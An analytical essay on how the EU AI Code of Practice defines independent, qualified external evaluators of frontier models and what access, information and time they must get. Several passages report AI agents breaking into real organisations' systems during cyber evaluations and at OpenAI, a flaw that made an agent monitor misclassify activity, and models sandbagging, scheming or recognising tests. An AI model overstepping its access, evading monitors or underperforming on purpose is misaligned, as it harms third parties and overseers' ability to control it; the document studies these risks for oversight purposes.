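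The Code's requirement of "suitable" conflict-of-interest policies may help a little. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper about private bodies that would check AI developers, finds political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which evaluators can manage by disclosing them and withdrawing from affected cases. For example, an official can declare a shareholding but is unlikely to disclose that a minister would welcome a favourable evaluation.

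### Dependence on future access

Even an evaluator with its own money and computers needs the provider's permission to test the next unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access. Adan and colleagues make a related point about researchers who use a company's infrastructure, drawing on Whittaker's idea of "structural capture". The argument that this reliance is itself dependence has four premises:

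1. Nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission.
2. The company can choose a different evaluator for its next model without giving a reason.
3. An evaluator that exists to test such models therefore has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if the company never threatens it.
4. Anyone who relies on a company for something essential, which the company can withhold at will, is operationally dependent on that company.

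If all four are true, evaluators that exist to test unreleased models are not "independent external" under the Code.

If this argument were right, almost no specialist evaluator could qualify, and every company could use the exemption for a failed search. The drafters cannot have meant to create a duty that nobody could fulfil. The Code also weakens the second premise, because a signatory can replace a critical evaluator but must normally give some qualified evaluator access to its next model.

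This protects evaluators as a group better than it protects any one of them, because a company can replace a critic more easily when more evaluators could do the job. Each evaluator has some bargaining power while qualified ones are scarce. A larger supply would weaken that power, though it would also make outside testing easier to arrange.

A defender of the present arrangement could also dispute the third premise on the grounds that an evaluator that softened its reports would lose the credibility that makes its work valuable. This is a real incentive, but it works only if outsiders can detect the softening, which confidential contracts and unpublished reports make difficult. Concern for reputation did not prevent the problem in finance, where, according to Brundage and colleagues, auditing became "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. The financial auditors feared losing fees rather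 than access, but the pressure is similar.

There is little direct evidence of how often the pressure changes an AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe this as possible but do not document a case. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, because an evaluator that left out a finding to please a company would be unlikely to disclose it.

The fourth premise is the weakest as a reading of the Code. Hoping for future access from a company does not make an evaluator dependent on it. As with fees, it helps to ask whether the evaluator could carry on if the company never gave it access again. An evaluator that tests models from six companies could, but one that tests only a single company's models could not, so it is dependent in substance even if it takes no money from that company. For most evaluators, the need for future access is a conflict of interest that they must manage,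 and it amounts to forbidden dependence only when it is concentrated on one company.

Contracts can partly protect an evaluator's independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that the company cannot restrict them once the evaluator finds something worrying. An agreement covering the next three models would also make it harder for the company to punish a critical report on the first. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues add that mandatory audits, standard contract terms and oversight by a regulator have reduced similar pressures in other fields.

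### The audit rules of the Digital Services Act

The EU already has more detailed independence rules for the yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires the platform to pay for the audit and sets conditions for the auditor.

| Matter | The Code's definition | Digital Services Act audits |
|---|---|---|
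| Payment by the company | Not mentioned | Required |
| Fees that depend on the result | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Other services on the same matters | Not mentioned | Forbidden for 12 months before and after the audit |
| Years with the same auditor | No limit | At most 10 in a row |
| Conflicts of interest | "Suitable" policies | None allowed |
| Declaration of interests | Not required | Part of the audit report |
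| Share of income from one client | No limit | No limit |
| Wait for former employees | None | None specified |

The ban on other services addresses the risk that an auditor will be lenient with a company to protect a more profitable consulting contract. The Counter Extremism Project called for separating auditing from consulting for this reason in *Proposed Digital Services Act Recommendations for strengthening auditing regime* (2021), when the Digital Services Act was still a draft.

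*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform to check the auditor's independence before choosing it and bars the platform from influencing the auditor's methods or conclusions. The audit contract must be attached to the report. An auditor that also did the previous audit must explain how it stayed objective.

Some of these rules would change little if the AI Office or the drafters of a future Code adopted them. A fee that depends on the result already conflicts with freedom from the company's control, so an express ban would mainly prevent disputes. An evaluator that started in 2025 would not reach the ten-year limit until 2035.

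The 12-month ban would change much more. The Commission's regulation defines "other services" broadly enough to include isolated tests that a platform orders for internal purposes. Under an equivalent rule, an evaluator that an AI provider paid in March to test an early version of a model could be disqualified from carrying out the required evaluation in September. Since the most capable models may need a new assessment every six months, the periods before and after each evaluation would overlap, and an evaluator would in effect have to choose between required evaluations and all other related work for that provider.

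Such a ban would remove a strong incentive for evaluators to please the provider, but it would also reduce the number of candidates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI. With fewer candidates, providers could more easily use the failed-search exemption. The ban could also waste knowledge, because an evaluator that has seen an early version of a model may find problems in the final version faster.

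Banning conflicts of interest outright would affect the former employee and the donor. The employee with €400,000 of shares would probably have to sell them or stay out of the evaluation. The compromise of using recent employees as subcontractors might also fail, because the Commission requires each subcontractor in a platform audit to be independent. The donor's shareholding would be harder to dismiss than under the Code, although Article 37 does not mention an auditor's donors either.

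The disclosure rules would be the easiest to adopt. If the Model Report included a declaration of interests and a copy of the contract, the AI Office could see the client that supplies 60% of the evaluator's income, the cancellable credits and the right to rewrite conclusions, and no evaluator would be excluded in advance. The AI Office would still have to decide how much income from one client is too much and how long a former employee should wait, because Article 37 sets no figure for either.

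The same Act sets a stricter standard for academics who want a platform's data to study systemic risks. Under Article 40, they must be "independent from commercial interests" and disclose who funds the research, and a national regulator decides whether they qualify. Applied to AI evaluators, that standard would probably exclude any organisation that depends on fees from AI companies. It would work only if grants, governments or a common fund paid for the evaluations.

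## Expertise, information security and confidentiality

An independent evaluator must also be "adequately qualified". Appendix 3.5 of the Code makes this depend on three conditions, and the evaluator has to meet all of them:

- Expertise: the evaluator has "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and is "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations".
- Information security: it has "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place".
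- Confidentiality: it has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

### Knowledge of the risk and skill in testing

The expertise condition requires both knowledge of the risk and experience of testing models. A virologist who has never tested a model does not meet it, nor does a skilled tester who knows nothing about viruses, but an organisation that employs both can. The Code does not specify how much expertise is "significant", or whether a new organisation counts as experienced because its staff are. It presumably does, since otherwise experienced testers would stop qualifying when they founded their own organisation.

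An evaluator has to be a single person or organisation, so a virology laboratory and a firm that tests AI models could not apply together. Neither would qualify alone, but one could hire the other's experts as subcontractors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends allowing such subcontracting, or a consortium, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable.

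"Technically skilled" is easier to interpret than "significant" because outside evaluations must follow the rest of Appendix 3. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the "misuse actors" in the scenario. If the scenario involves criminals who can retrain a model and give it custom tools, an evaluator who only types questions into a chat window is not skilled enough. Appendix 3.1 also requires results that are accurate in the test setting, meaningful outside it and reproducible, so an evaluator needs to know some statistics, for instance to choose a large enough sample or check how often human graders agree.

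### Cyber offence and biological risk

The required domain expertise is specific to a risk, and a comparison of cyber offence with biological risk shows why.

Tests on a mock network, such as the capture-the-flag challenges in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), are easy to score because the model either retrieves the hidden information or doesn't. Building the network is difficult because the evaluator has to choose security flaws of realistic difficulty, keep the targets running and confirm that the challenge is solvable. Failure at an impossible task doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. A biologist reading the logs might not notice that the model had found the right route and failed only because the target machine was offline.

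Biological risk is nearly the reverse. Evaluators cannot let a model attempt a real attack, so they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work or studies of how much the model helps people with a harmless task. These substitutes are fairly easy to set up but hard to score. The evaluator has to judge whether a long answer would help a real attacker, which depends on which steps are difficult in practice and which information is already in textbooks.

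Suppose a cybersecurity firm grades 100 such answers and marks 70 as dangerous. A virologist then regrades them and finds that 40 of the 70 only repeat textbook material, while 10 of the 30 that the firm considered harmless contain practical help a novice would lack. There are therefore 40 dangerous answers, and the firm missed 10 of them. Its report would have overstated the total while directing the company's attention away from some of the worst answers.

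Some skills carry over from one risk area to another, including statistics and the ability to get a model's best performance. An organisation that tests for one risk can therefore expand to another by hiring specialists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has covered chemical and biological misuse, cyber offence, manipulation of people's beliefs and autonomous behaviour. But a good record in one area is not enough to qualify an evaluator in another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* similarly proposes limiting official approval to defined categories of work.

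### Whether Appendix 3.4 applies to outsiders

Appendix 3.4 of the Code contains a more concrete list. It requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, and gives three "indicative qualifications":

1. A PhD or recognised, peer-reviewed publications on a subject relevant to the risk, or comparable experience in research or engineering.
2. Having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used.
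3. Three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or from work with "directly transferable knowledge".

The Code leaves some doubt about whether this list binds outside evaluators or only the company's own teams.

Appendix 3.4 can be read as applying to outside evaluators because it covers "the teams responsible for conducting the model evaluations" without limiting them to internal teams. Outside evaluators also conduct their evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes 3.4. The last sentence of 3.4 lets a company rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that the evaluator has enough staff. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute reads the two appendices together and says that outside evaluators need relevant technical expertise, which may be "academic or professional".

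The case against applying all of Appendix 3.4 to external evaluators relies mainly on Measure 7.3, which sets out what the company must report about the resources it gave to testers. The measure lists "internal model evaluation teams (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)" separately from "independent external evaluators pursuant to Appendix 3.5". Appendix 3.5 has its own qualification conditions and refers to Appendix 3.4 only for access, information, time and other resources. That reference would be unnecessary if all of Appendix 3.4 already applied to external evaluators. The sentence about staffing also fits this reading, because staffing is one of those resources.

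The case against applying the list of qualifications to external evaluators is somewhat stronger, but the answer matters less than one might expect. The qualifications are only "indicative", and the list ends with "or", so even an internal team needs no particular one of them. Whether or not the list applies, a company would have a weak case for rejecting an external team merely because none of its members has a PhD. A company also could not accept an external evaluator on the strength of one qualification alone. Three years at a biosecurity institute are good evidence of domain expertise, but Appendix 3.5 also requires experience in testing models. For external evaluators, the list is best used as evidence of what the drafters considered real expertise.

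### What "appropriate" security means

The security condition for evaluators does not specify a security level or certificate. Appendix 4 sets out detailed measures for the companies, including encryption "with at least 256-bit security", but these do not bind evaluators directly.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The protection an evaluator needs therefore depends on what it handles and what could go wrong. The Code does not explain the difference between "internal" and "external" protocols. Internal protocols plausibly cover the evaluator's staff, devices and offices, while external ones cover its exchanges with the company, subcontractors and cloud services.

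The table gives a plausible reading of the condition for four situations.

| What the evaluator handles | Main danger | Plausible protection |
|---|---|---|
| A login to an unreleased model with few safeguards | A thief uses the model without restrictions | Named users, multi-factor authentication, session logs |
| A copy of the model's parameters | A theft that nobody can undo | Encryption, a register of devices, restricted rooms |
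| Hazardous biological questions and answers | The collection itself helps an attacker | Few readers, separate storage, deletion after use |
| A model that attempts cyberattacks | The model reaches real systems | An isolated network, live monitoring, a way to stop the run |

A model's parameters need the most protection. The company must defend them against attackers at least as capable as a team of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. An evaluator that holds a copy needs similar defences, because a copy stolen from the evaluator would be just as valuable to a thief. Few small organisations could afford such defences, so the parameters usually stay with the company and the evaluator tests the model remotely or on the company's premises.

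Evaluators can reduce the danger of biological tests by using substitute tasks. Measure 3.2 lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an example method. In these, the model attempts a harmless task that uses skills similar to those required for the dangerous, classified one. The evaluator needs less security, but its conclusion is weaker because it depends on evidence that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

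### Containing the model

Security failures at an evaluator can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been working in or with a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months.

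"Information security" seems to include containing the model being tested as well as protecting the evaluator's own information, because the glossary ties appropriate protocols to the mitigation of systemic risk. An evaluator whose tests broke into other companies' systems would not be serving that purpose, even if it kept its own files safe. Poor containment would also cast doubt on the evaluator's technical skill.

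Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an idea of what a company may now expect of evaluators. Anthropic asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a hardened, isolated environment, with no internet access by default, and to verify the isolation before each evaluation. It also asks them to state the limits of the exercise in every prompt and to monitor each run live, so they can stop it if the model exceeds those limits. It makes sense for evaluators to do this monitoring themselves, because under the Code a company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without express permission.

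These practices look reasonable, but they show how much influence a company has over what counts as "appropriate". Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them with the new practices in place. A signatory that released a model during such a pause would not be exempt because of the pause alone. It would still have to show that it had searched for an evaluator with appropriate security and failed to find one.

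### Background checks

Appendix 4.4 requires background checks on "employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably obtain, "read or write access to unreleased model parameters" or to the systems that control this access. The duty to give outside evaluators adequate access is "without prejudice" to this rule, so an evaluator's right to access does not exempt it from a check.

Whether the rule requires a check depends on the type of access. Someone who sends prompts to a model and reads its answers cannot read its parameters, so the rule does not require a check. Someone who works inside the company with an employee's permissions may well need one. Evaluators who study a model's internal calculations fall between these cases. They may not see the parameters themselves, but they might need tools that could expose them.

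"Unreleased" refers to the parameters, so the rule can still apply to a model that millions of people use, until the company makes its parameters publicly available for download.

The Code does not specify what a security check on evaluators should look for or who should carry it out. A company that runs the check itself could reject an evaluator's most critical expert on security grounds with little explanation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would have an oversight body or a trusted third party check evaluators and their staff instead. The Code permits a version of this, because a company may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective.

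### Confidentiality and publication

The confidentiality condition applies only if the evaluator needs commercially confidential information. An evaluator that tests a released model through its public interface, using its own tasks, may not need any, so it could qualify without signing a confidentiality agreement. Almost every evaluator that tests a model before release will need an agreement, because the model's abilities and launch date are sensitive.

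The Code does not define "commercially confidential information", so in practice the contract does. If the contract covers only the model's design, training data and launch date, the evaluator can publish its results once the model is released. If it also covers the model's outputs and everything derived from them, even the success rates that the evaluator measured are confidential. The condition requires evaluators to protect confidential information but does not require them to accept the broader definition, and a measurement that the evaluator made itself is not obviously the company's information.

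Companies have nevertheless been able to insist on a great deal of secrecy. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators generally work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and that companies sometimes do not even name the evaluator.

Measure 7.4 requires the company to include any available reports from its external evaluators in the Model Report, but only as far as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". This gives evaluators some protection, because the company cannot publish a report, or only the favourable parts of it, against the evaluator's wishes.

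It is less clear whether Measure 7.4 also lets an evaluator publish when the company objects. The word "maintain" suggests that the evaluator already had control, and a contract that removed all control would fit badly with the measure. But the measure concerns the contents of the Model Report and expressly preserves existing confidentiality obligations. An evaluator that had signed away its right to publish would take a considerable legal risk by relying on Measure 7.4 alone. Evaluators should therefore negotiate the right to publish before they start work.

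Confidentiality is a much weaker reason for withholding results from the AI Office. A company can waive an obligation that exists for its own benefit. Measure 7.3 also requires the Model Report to contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and makes no exception for tests by outsiders.

Evaluators who test a model after release have a firmer right to publish than those who test it before. Under Measure 3.5, a company's disclosure procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The company also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for evaluations before release, although one of six weeks from the launch date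 would protect most commercial secrets about the launch.

An evaluator can use confidential material and still publish criticism. METR, an American evaluation nonprofit, used non-public material from Anthropic in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and still published its view that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) released an updated review alongside the original and described the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted text and assessed the redactions in the public version, which lets readers judge whether the company hid anything important. Anthropic had agreed to these reviews, which examined its written arguments and were not model evaluations under Appendix 3.5. They show that this arrangement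 is workable, but a less willing company could refuse it.

### The small circle of experts

One objection to the expertise condition is that it favours people who have worked at or for the leading AI companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models in the systemic-risk class. Few people can gain experience with unreleased models of this kind except through those companies. Even the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for which the chairs praised it.

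*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with company staff. It cites a warning published by the Center for Democracy & Technology that shared social networks and similar ideas about AI risk could produce a "monoculture". A financially independent evaluator from such a circle could still miss what the company missed, because both had learned to look for the same failures. That would defeat much of the purpose of an outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, lists the ability to "supplement expertise" among the benefits of outside assessment.

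The pool of evaluators is also geographically narrow. Adan and colleagues cite surveys of the field that found auditors concentrated in well-resourced places and people from the Global South consistently underrepresented. This matters most for harmful manipulation, because a model's attempt to influence voters may work differently in Romanian than in English, and the people best able to judge it may never have worked near an AI company.

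The main reply is that mistakes in testing a model's capabilities tend to make the model look safer than it is. Lowering the skill standard to admit more evaluators would therefore produce errors that mostly favour the company.

This reply is a convincing argument for requiring skill, but not for requiring credentials. Someone who has spent three years testing openly available models may be a much better tester than a former employee of an AI company. That person could qualify under the Code, since Appendix 3.5 requires experience with model evaluations but does not specify whose models. The greater danger is that a company in a hurry will choose people whose CVs resemble those of its own staff.

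Proficiency tests would be a fairer way to identify skill because the results would not depend on where applicants had worked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* takes the idea from forensic science, where laboratories analyse test cases, sometimes without knowing which cases are tests. For AI, an examiner could train a model to have a hidden ability that looks dangerous but is harmless, then see which applicants find it. However, an applicant who finds a planted ability may still miss one that nobody expected.

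Training and funding could increase the number of qualified evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the EU, has published guidance on best practice. The UK AI Security Institute describes this guidance as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators. Newcomers can learn from public guidance without first working at an AI company. The think tank interface has proposed that the AI Office and member states also fund competitions and grants to build up the market.

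Training new evaluators will take years, and companies need evaluations now. In the meantime, an experienced testing organisation could recruit virologists, election researchers or network engineers who have no ties to AI companies. The expertise condition already allows a team in which the recruits provide the domain expertise and existing staff provide the experience with models.

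## What access, information and time evaluators must be given

A skilled evaluator can miss a danger if the company provides only a chat window and three days for testing. Appendix 3.5 of the Code therefore requires signatories to give outside evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Appendix 3.4 lists the details, which also apply to the company's own testers.

The Code does not require the company to treat internal evaluation teams and external evaluators equally. However, the Model Report must describe what each group received, so the AI Office can compare them. The company can instead have the external evaluator report its access directly to the AI Office, which would help if the company and the evaluator disagreed about it.

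### Access to the model

Ordinary users type text and read the model's output. Appendix 3.4 lists several kinds of deeper access, which the company must provide "as appropriate".

| Access | What it is | What an evaluator may miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chains-of-thought | The reasoning a model writes out before it answers | Whether a failure came from lack of skill, a refusal or deliberate underperformance |
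| The version with the fewest safeguards | Often a "helpful-only" model, without the training to refuse harmful requests | Abilities open to an attacker who gets around the refusals |
| Logits | The raw scores a model gives to each possible next word or word fragment | Dangerous answers too rare to turn up in a sample |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers inside a model as it processes text | Signs that the model recognises a test or is hiding an ability |
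| Gradients | Numbers showing how small changes to the input or parameters would change the output | Weak points in the safeguards that trial and error would rarely find |

Deeper kinds of access, such as access to logits, can help evaluators detect risks that sampling misses. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it, but if a million users asked the same question, about 100 would receive it. With logits, the evaluator can calculate the probability of that answer without waiting for it to appear.

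"As appropriate" means that access depends on the purpose of the test. A study of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work would gain a great deal from a helpful-only version but little from gradients. For loss of control, activations may be essential. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that a model capable of deception could behave well because it recognises a test. The model may not mention this in its chain-of-thought, so evaluators need to examine its activations.

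The Code also requires companies to consider the security risks of deeper access and to "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations". A company could cite those risks to refuse access, but the duty to implement security measures makes a flat refusal hard to defend when a safer arrangement exists, such as letting the evaluator work on the company's own machines.

### Information, time and other resources

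The company must share information that suits the risk and the test method. The Code mentions the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The specifications include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts.

How an evaluator should interpret a score can depend on the training data. A model that saw the test questions during training may score well only because it memorised the answers. If the company removed virology papers from the data, a low score may be weak evidence of what the model could do after an attacker retrained it on a few of those papers. Evaluators who have the company's past results can look for gaps in its testing instead of repeating it.

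Evaluators also need enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. An evaluator might spend five of those days adapting its tests, three fixing faults, seven running the tests and five studying the results. With only five days in total, it could do little more than run tests it already had.

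The 20 days are an example, so a company that allows 15 has not automatically broken its commitment, but it would need to explain why its case is unusual. A new test method could require more than 20 days, since the Code makes the time depend on the method "and its novelty".

A company that follows the Code's examples for both the search for an evaluator and the testing needs eight weeks before release, plus time to negotiate a contract. If the model changes during testing, the evaluator will have to repeat its most important tests on the final version.

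The remaining resources are computing power, staff and engineering support. With too little computing power, an evaluator can miss a danger. If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of independent attempts, an evaluator with enough computing power for only ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Engineering support matters because software faults and refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is.

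### Three levels of access

The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave companies a lot of discretion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three defined levels to make these terms more concrete. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

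| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, chains-of-thought, helpful-only version, earlier versions from training, safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of output words, responses of safety filters | Activations, gradients, full logits, direct access to safety filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal results | Tool settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
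| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the results |
| Matching term in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces missed dangers and false alarms, and lets outsiders check a company's claims. They also argue that one kind of access cannot fully replace another. Even complete documentation may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour), and an evaluator with only a week can make limited use of deep access.

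The last row of the table is the most debatable part of the proposal. The Code's definition of "appropriate" mentions all three terms, and Charnock and colleagues treat them as three standards, with Level 1 as the minimum. But Appendix 3.2 requires at least "state-of-the-art" techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and its examples include fine-tuning (further training), which evaluators can do only at Level 2 or above.

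Level 1 therefore looks too low for most full evaluations before release. The paper suggests it for minor updates, but these will often need no outside evaluation because they qualify as similarly safe models. The paper also warns that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code.

"Best practice" would also be a weak minimum because the glossary defines it by what providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. Providers could keep the standard low by agreeing that shallow access is enough. "State of the art" refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology, so it does not depend on providers' agreement.

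The main drawback of deeper access is the security risk. Researchers have used the probabilities of a model's output words to work out details of its architecture. Deeper access could help a malicious evaluator reconstruct some of the model's parameters, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help attackers. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

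Companies can reduce these risks without keeping evaluators out. They can offer many of the tools for studying a model's internals through a controlled interface, which keeps the parameters on their servers, and they can issue accounts that expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues conclude that Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies but are more cautious about Level 3, partly because some privacy technology that would make it safer is still too slow for very large models.

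### What evaluators have received

Most of the access companies are known to have given before 2026 falls short of Level 2, and some of it falls short of Level 1. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the time in the Code's example. They found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no trial in which outsiders had full access to the internals of a closed model.

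In another case, OpenAI told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was better than no information, but METR had no way to verify it.

Government institutes have sometimes received more. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. The paper's evidence of access to fine-tuning and output probabilities comes from two separate OpenAI documents from 2023. These show that each kind of access is technically possible, but not that any one evaluator received the whole Level 2 package. Because the paper relies on public documents, it may have missed access that companies gave in confidence.

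*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, reports that most outside evaluators in 2026 still tested models through a remote interface. Some received versions without safeguards, and METR also assessed models that companies were using only internally.

METR went further in two cases by working inside the companies. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote test of the model would probably have missed it.

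In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

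Both visits were shorter than the Code's figure of 20 business days, although that figure concerns tests of a model, and these visits examined a monitoring system and an incident. In one investigation, the investigators could not query the model at the centre of it, which shows that working inside the company does not guarantee adequate access.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 sets separate rules for the period after a model goes on the market. The company must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

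- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question,
- that version's chains-of-thought, if available, and
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, with its chains-of-thought if available.

The company may provide this access through a remote interface, on its premises or on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters. The requirement does not apply to similarly safe models, but it still applies if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

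Measure 3.5 does not repeat the three conditions for adequate qualification, so a company could, under its own published criteria, accept an independent doctoral student with a good idea and no record of testing models. The company may also set stricter criteria and security rules for the version with few safeguards than for the public version, which makes sense because a criminal would want the less protected version much more.

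These evaluators receive less help than those who test before release. Measure 3.5 does not mention activations, gradients or logits, and it guarantees no training data, engineering support or minimum period. It suits people who bring their own staff and methods. Because many of them can apply and they can pursue questions the company never thought of, they may still find problems that a better-equipped team missed.

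Their legal protection is clearer. The company may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for their testing or for publishing what they find, so it may not sue them or close their accounts. In return, evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the service without permission,
- intentionally misuse confidential user data,
- intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public, or
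- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. That period starts when the company learns of the findings, so an evaluator can report a problem as soon as it is sure of the result and write the rest of the paper while the company prepares a fix.

The protection does not clearly cover commercial retaliation, such as a company rejecting a critic's next application. Appendix 3.5 contains no equivalent protection for evaluators who test a model before release, even though they often see more secrets and need the company's cooperation more. These evaluators have to obtain it by contract.

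Measure 3.5 also bars the company from using the evaluators' results for anything except assessing and reducing systemic risk, and from training models on the inputs or outputs of their tests without express permission. Such training could teach a model to pass a particular test without making it safer in other situations.

### Embedded evaluation

The European Commission's *Call for participants*, which the AI Office published on 27 November 2026, describes embedded evaluations, in which qualified independent evaluators get "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This could show evaluators how the company uses a model internally, which deeper access to the finished model does not.

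Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything its agents do. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the first two points, because it happened during internal testing.

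Hosting evaluators on site can also improve the company's security. The GovAI paper points out that remote access exposes passwords and other credentials to theft over the internet. A company that hosts evaluators can give them its own computers and a locked room, as banks do for inspectors from the European Central Bank. But evaluators on site may see or overhear things unrelated to their task.

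The leading companies have supported the idea in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedded evaluators in 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. It is harder to define what "employee-like" means in practice.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, with more than 100 signatories. It sets five conditions:

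1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and manage conflicts of interest.
2. Companies host several organisations with different expertise and let them explain their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, subject only to brief and narrow redactions.
4. Companies do not retaliate, and evaluators can expect their funding to continue after a critical report.
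5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's "highly privileged employees" who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' sensitive data.

These conditions are stricter than the Code in several ways. The first rules out any other significant business between the evaluator and the company, which the Code does not mention. The fourth covers evaluators before release as well as after. The fifth replaces "adequate" access with access to the same tools as the company's own risk team, which outsiders can check. Many signatories run or work for organisations that could be hired to do these evaluations, so they have an interest in wide access and secure funding. That does not make the conditions wrong, but companies will probably want to negotiate them.

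Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the company's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or refute. The focus is scheming, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a company should be able to make:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
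2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The company would have detected any reasoning aimed at subversion.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. To check the first claim, Apollo Research would examine versions of the model from different stages of training, along with its training tasks and reward signals. Checking the third requires records of how the company uses the model internally. If the company refuses to provide them, the evaluator can report that the claim remains unverified, so the refusal has a visible consequence.

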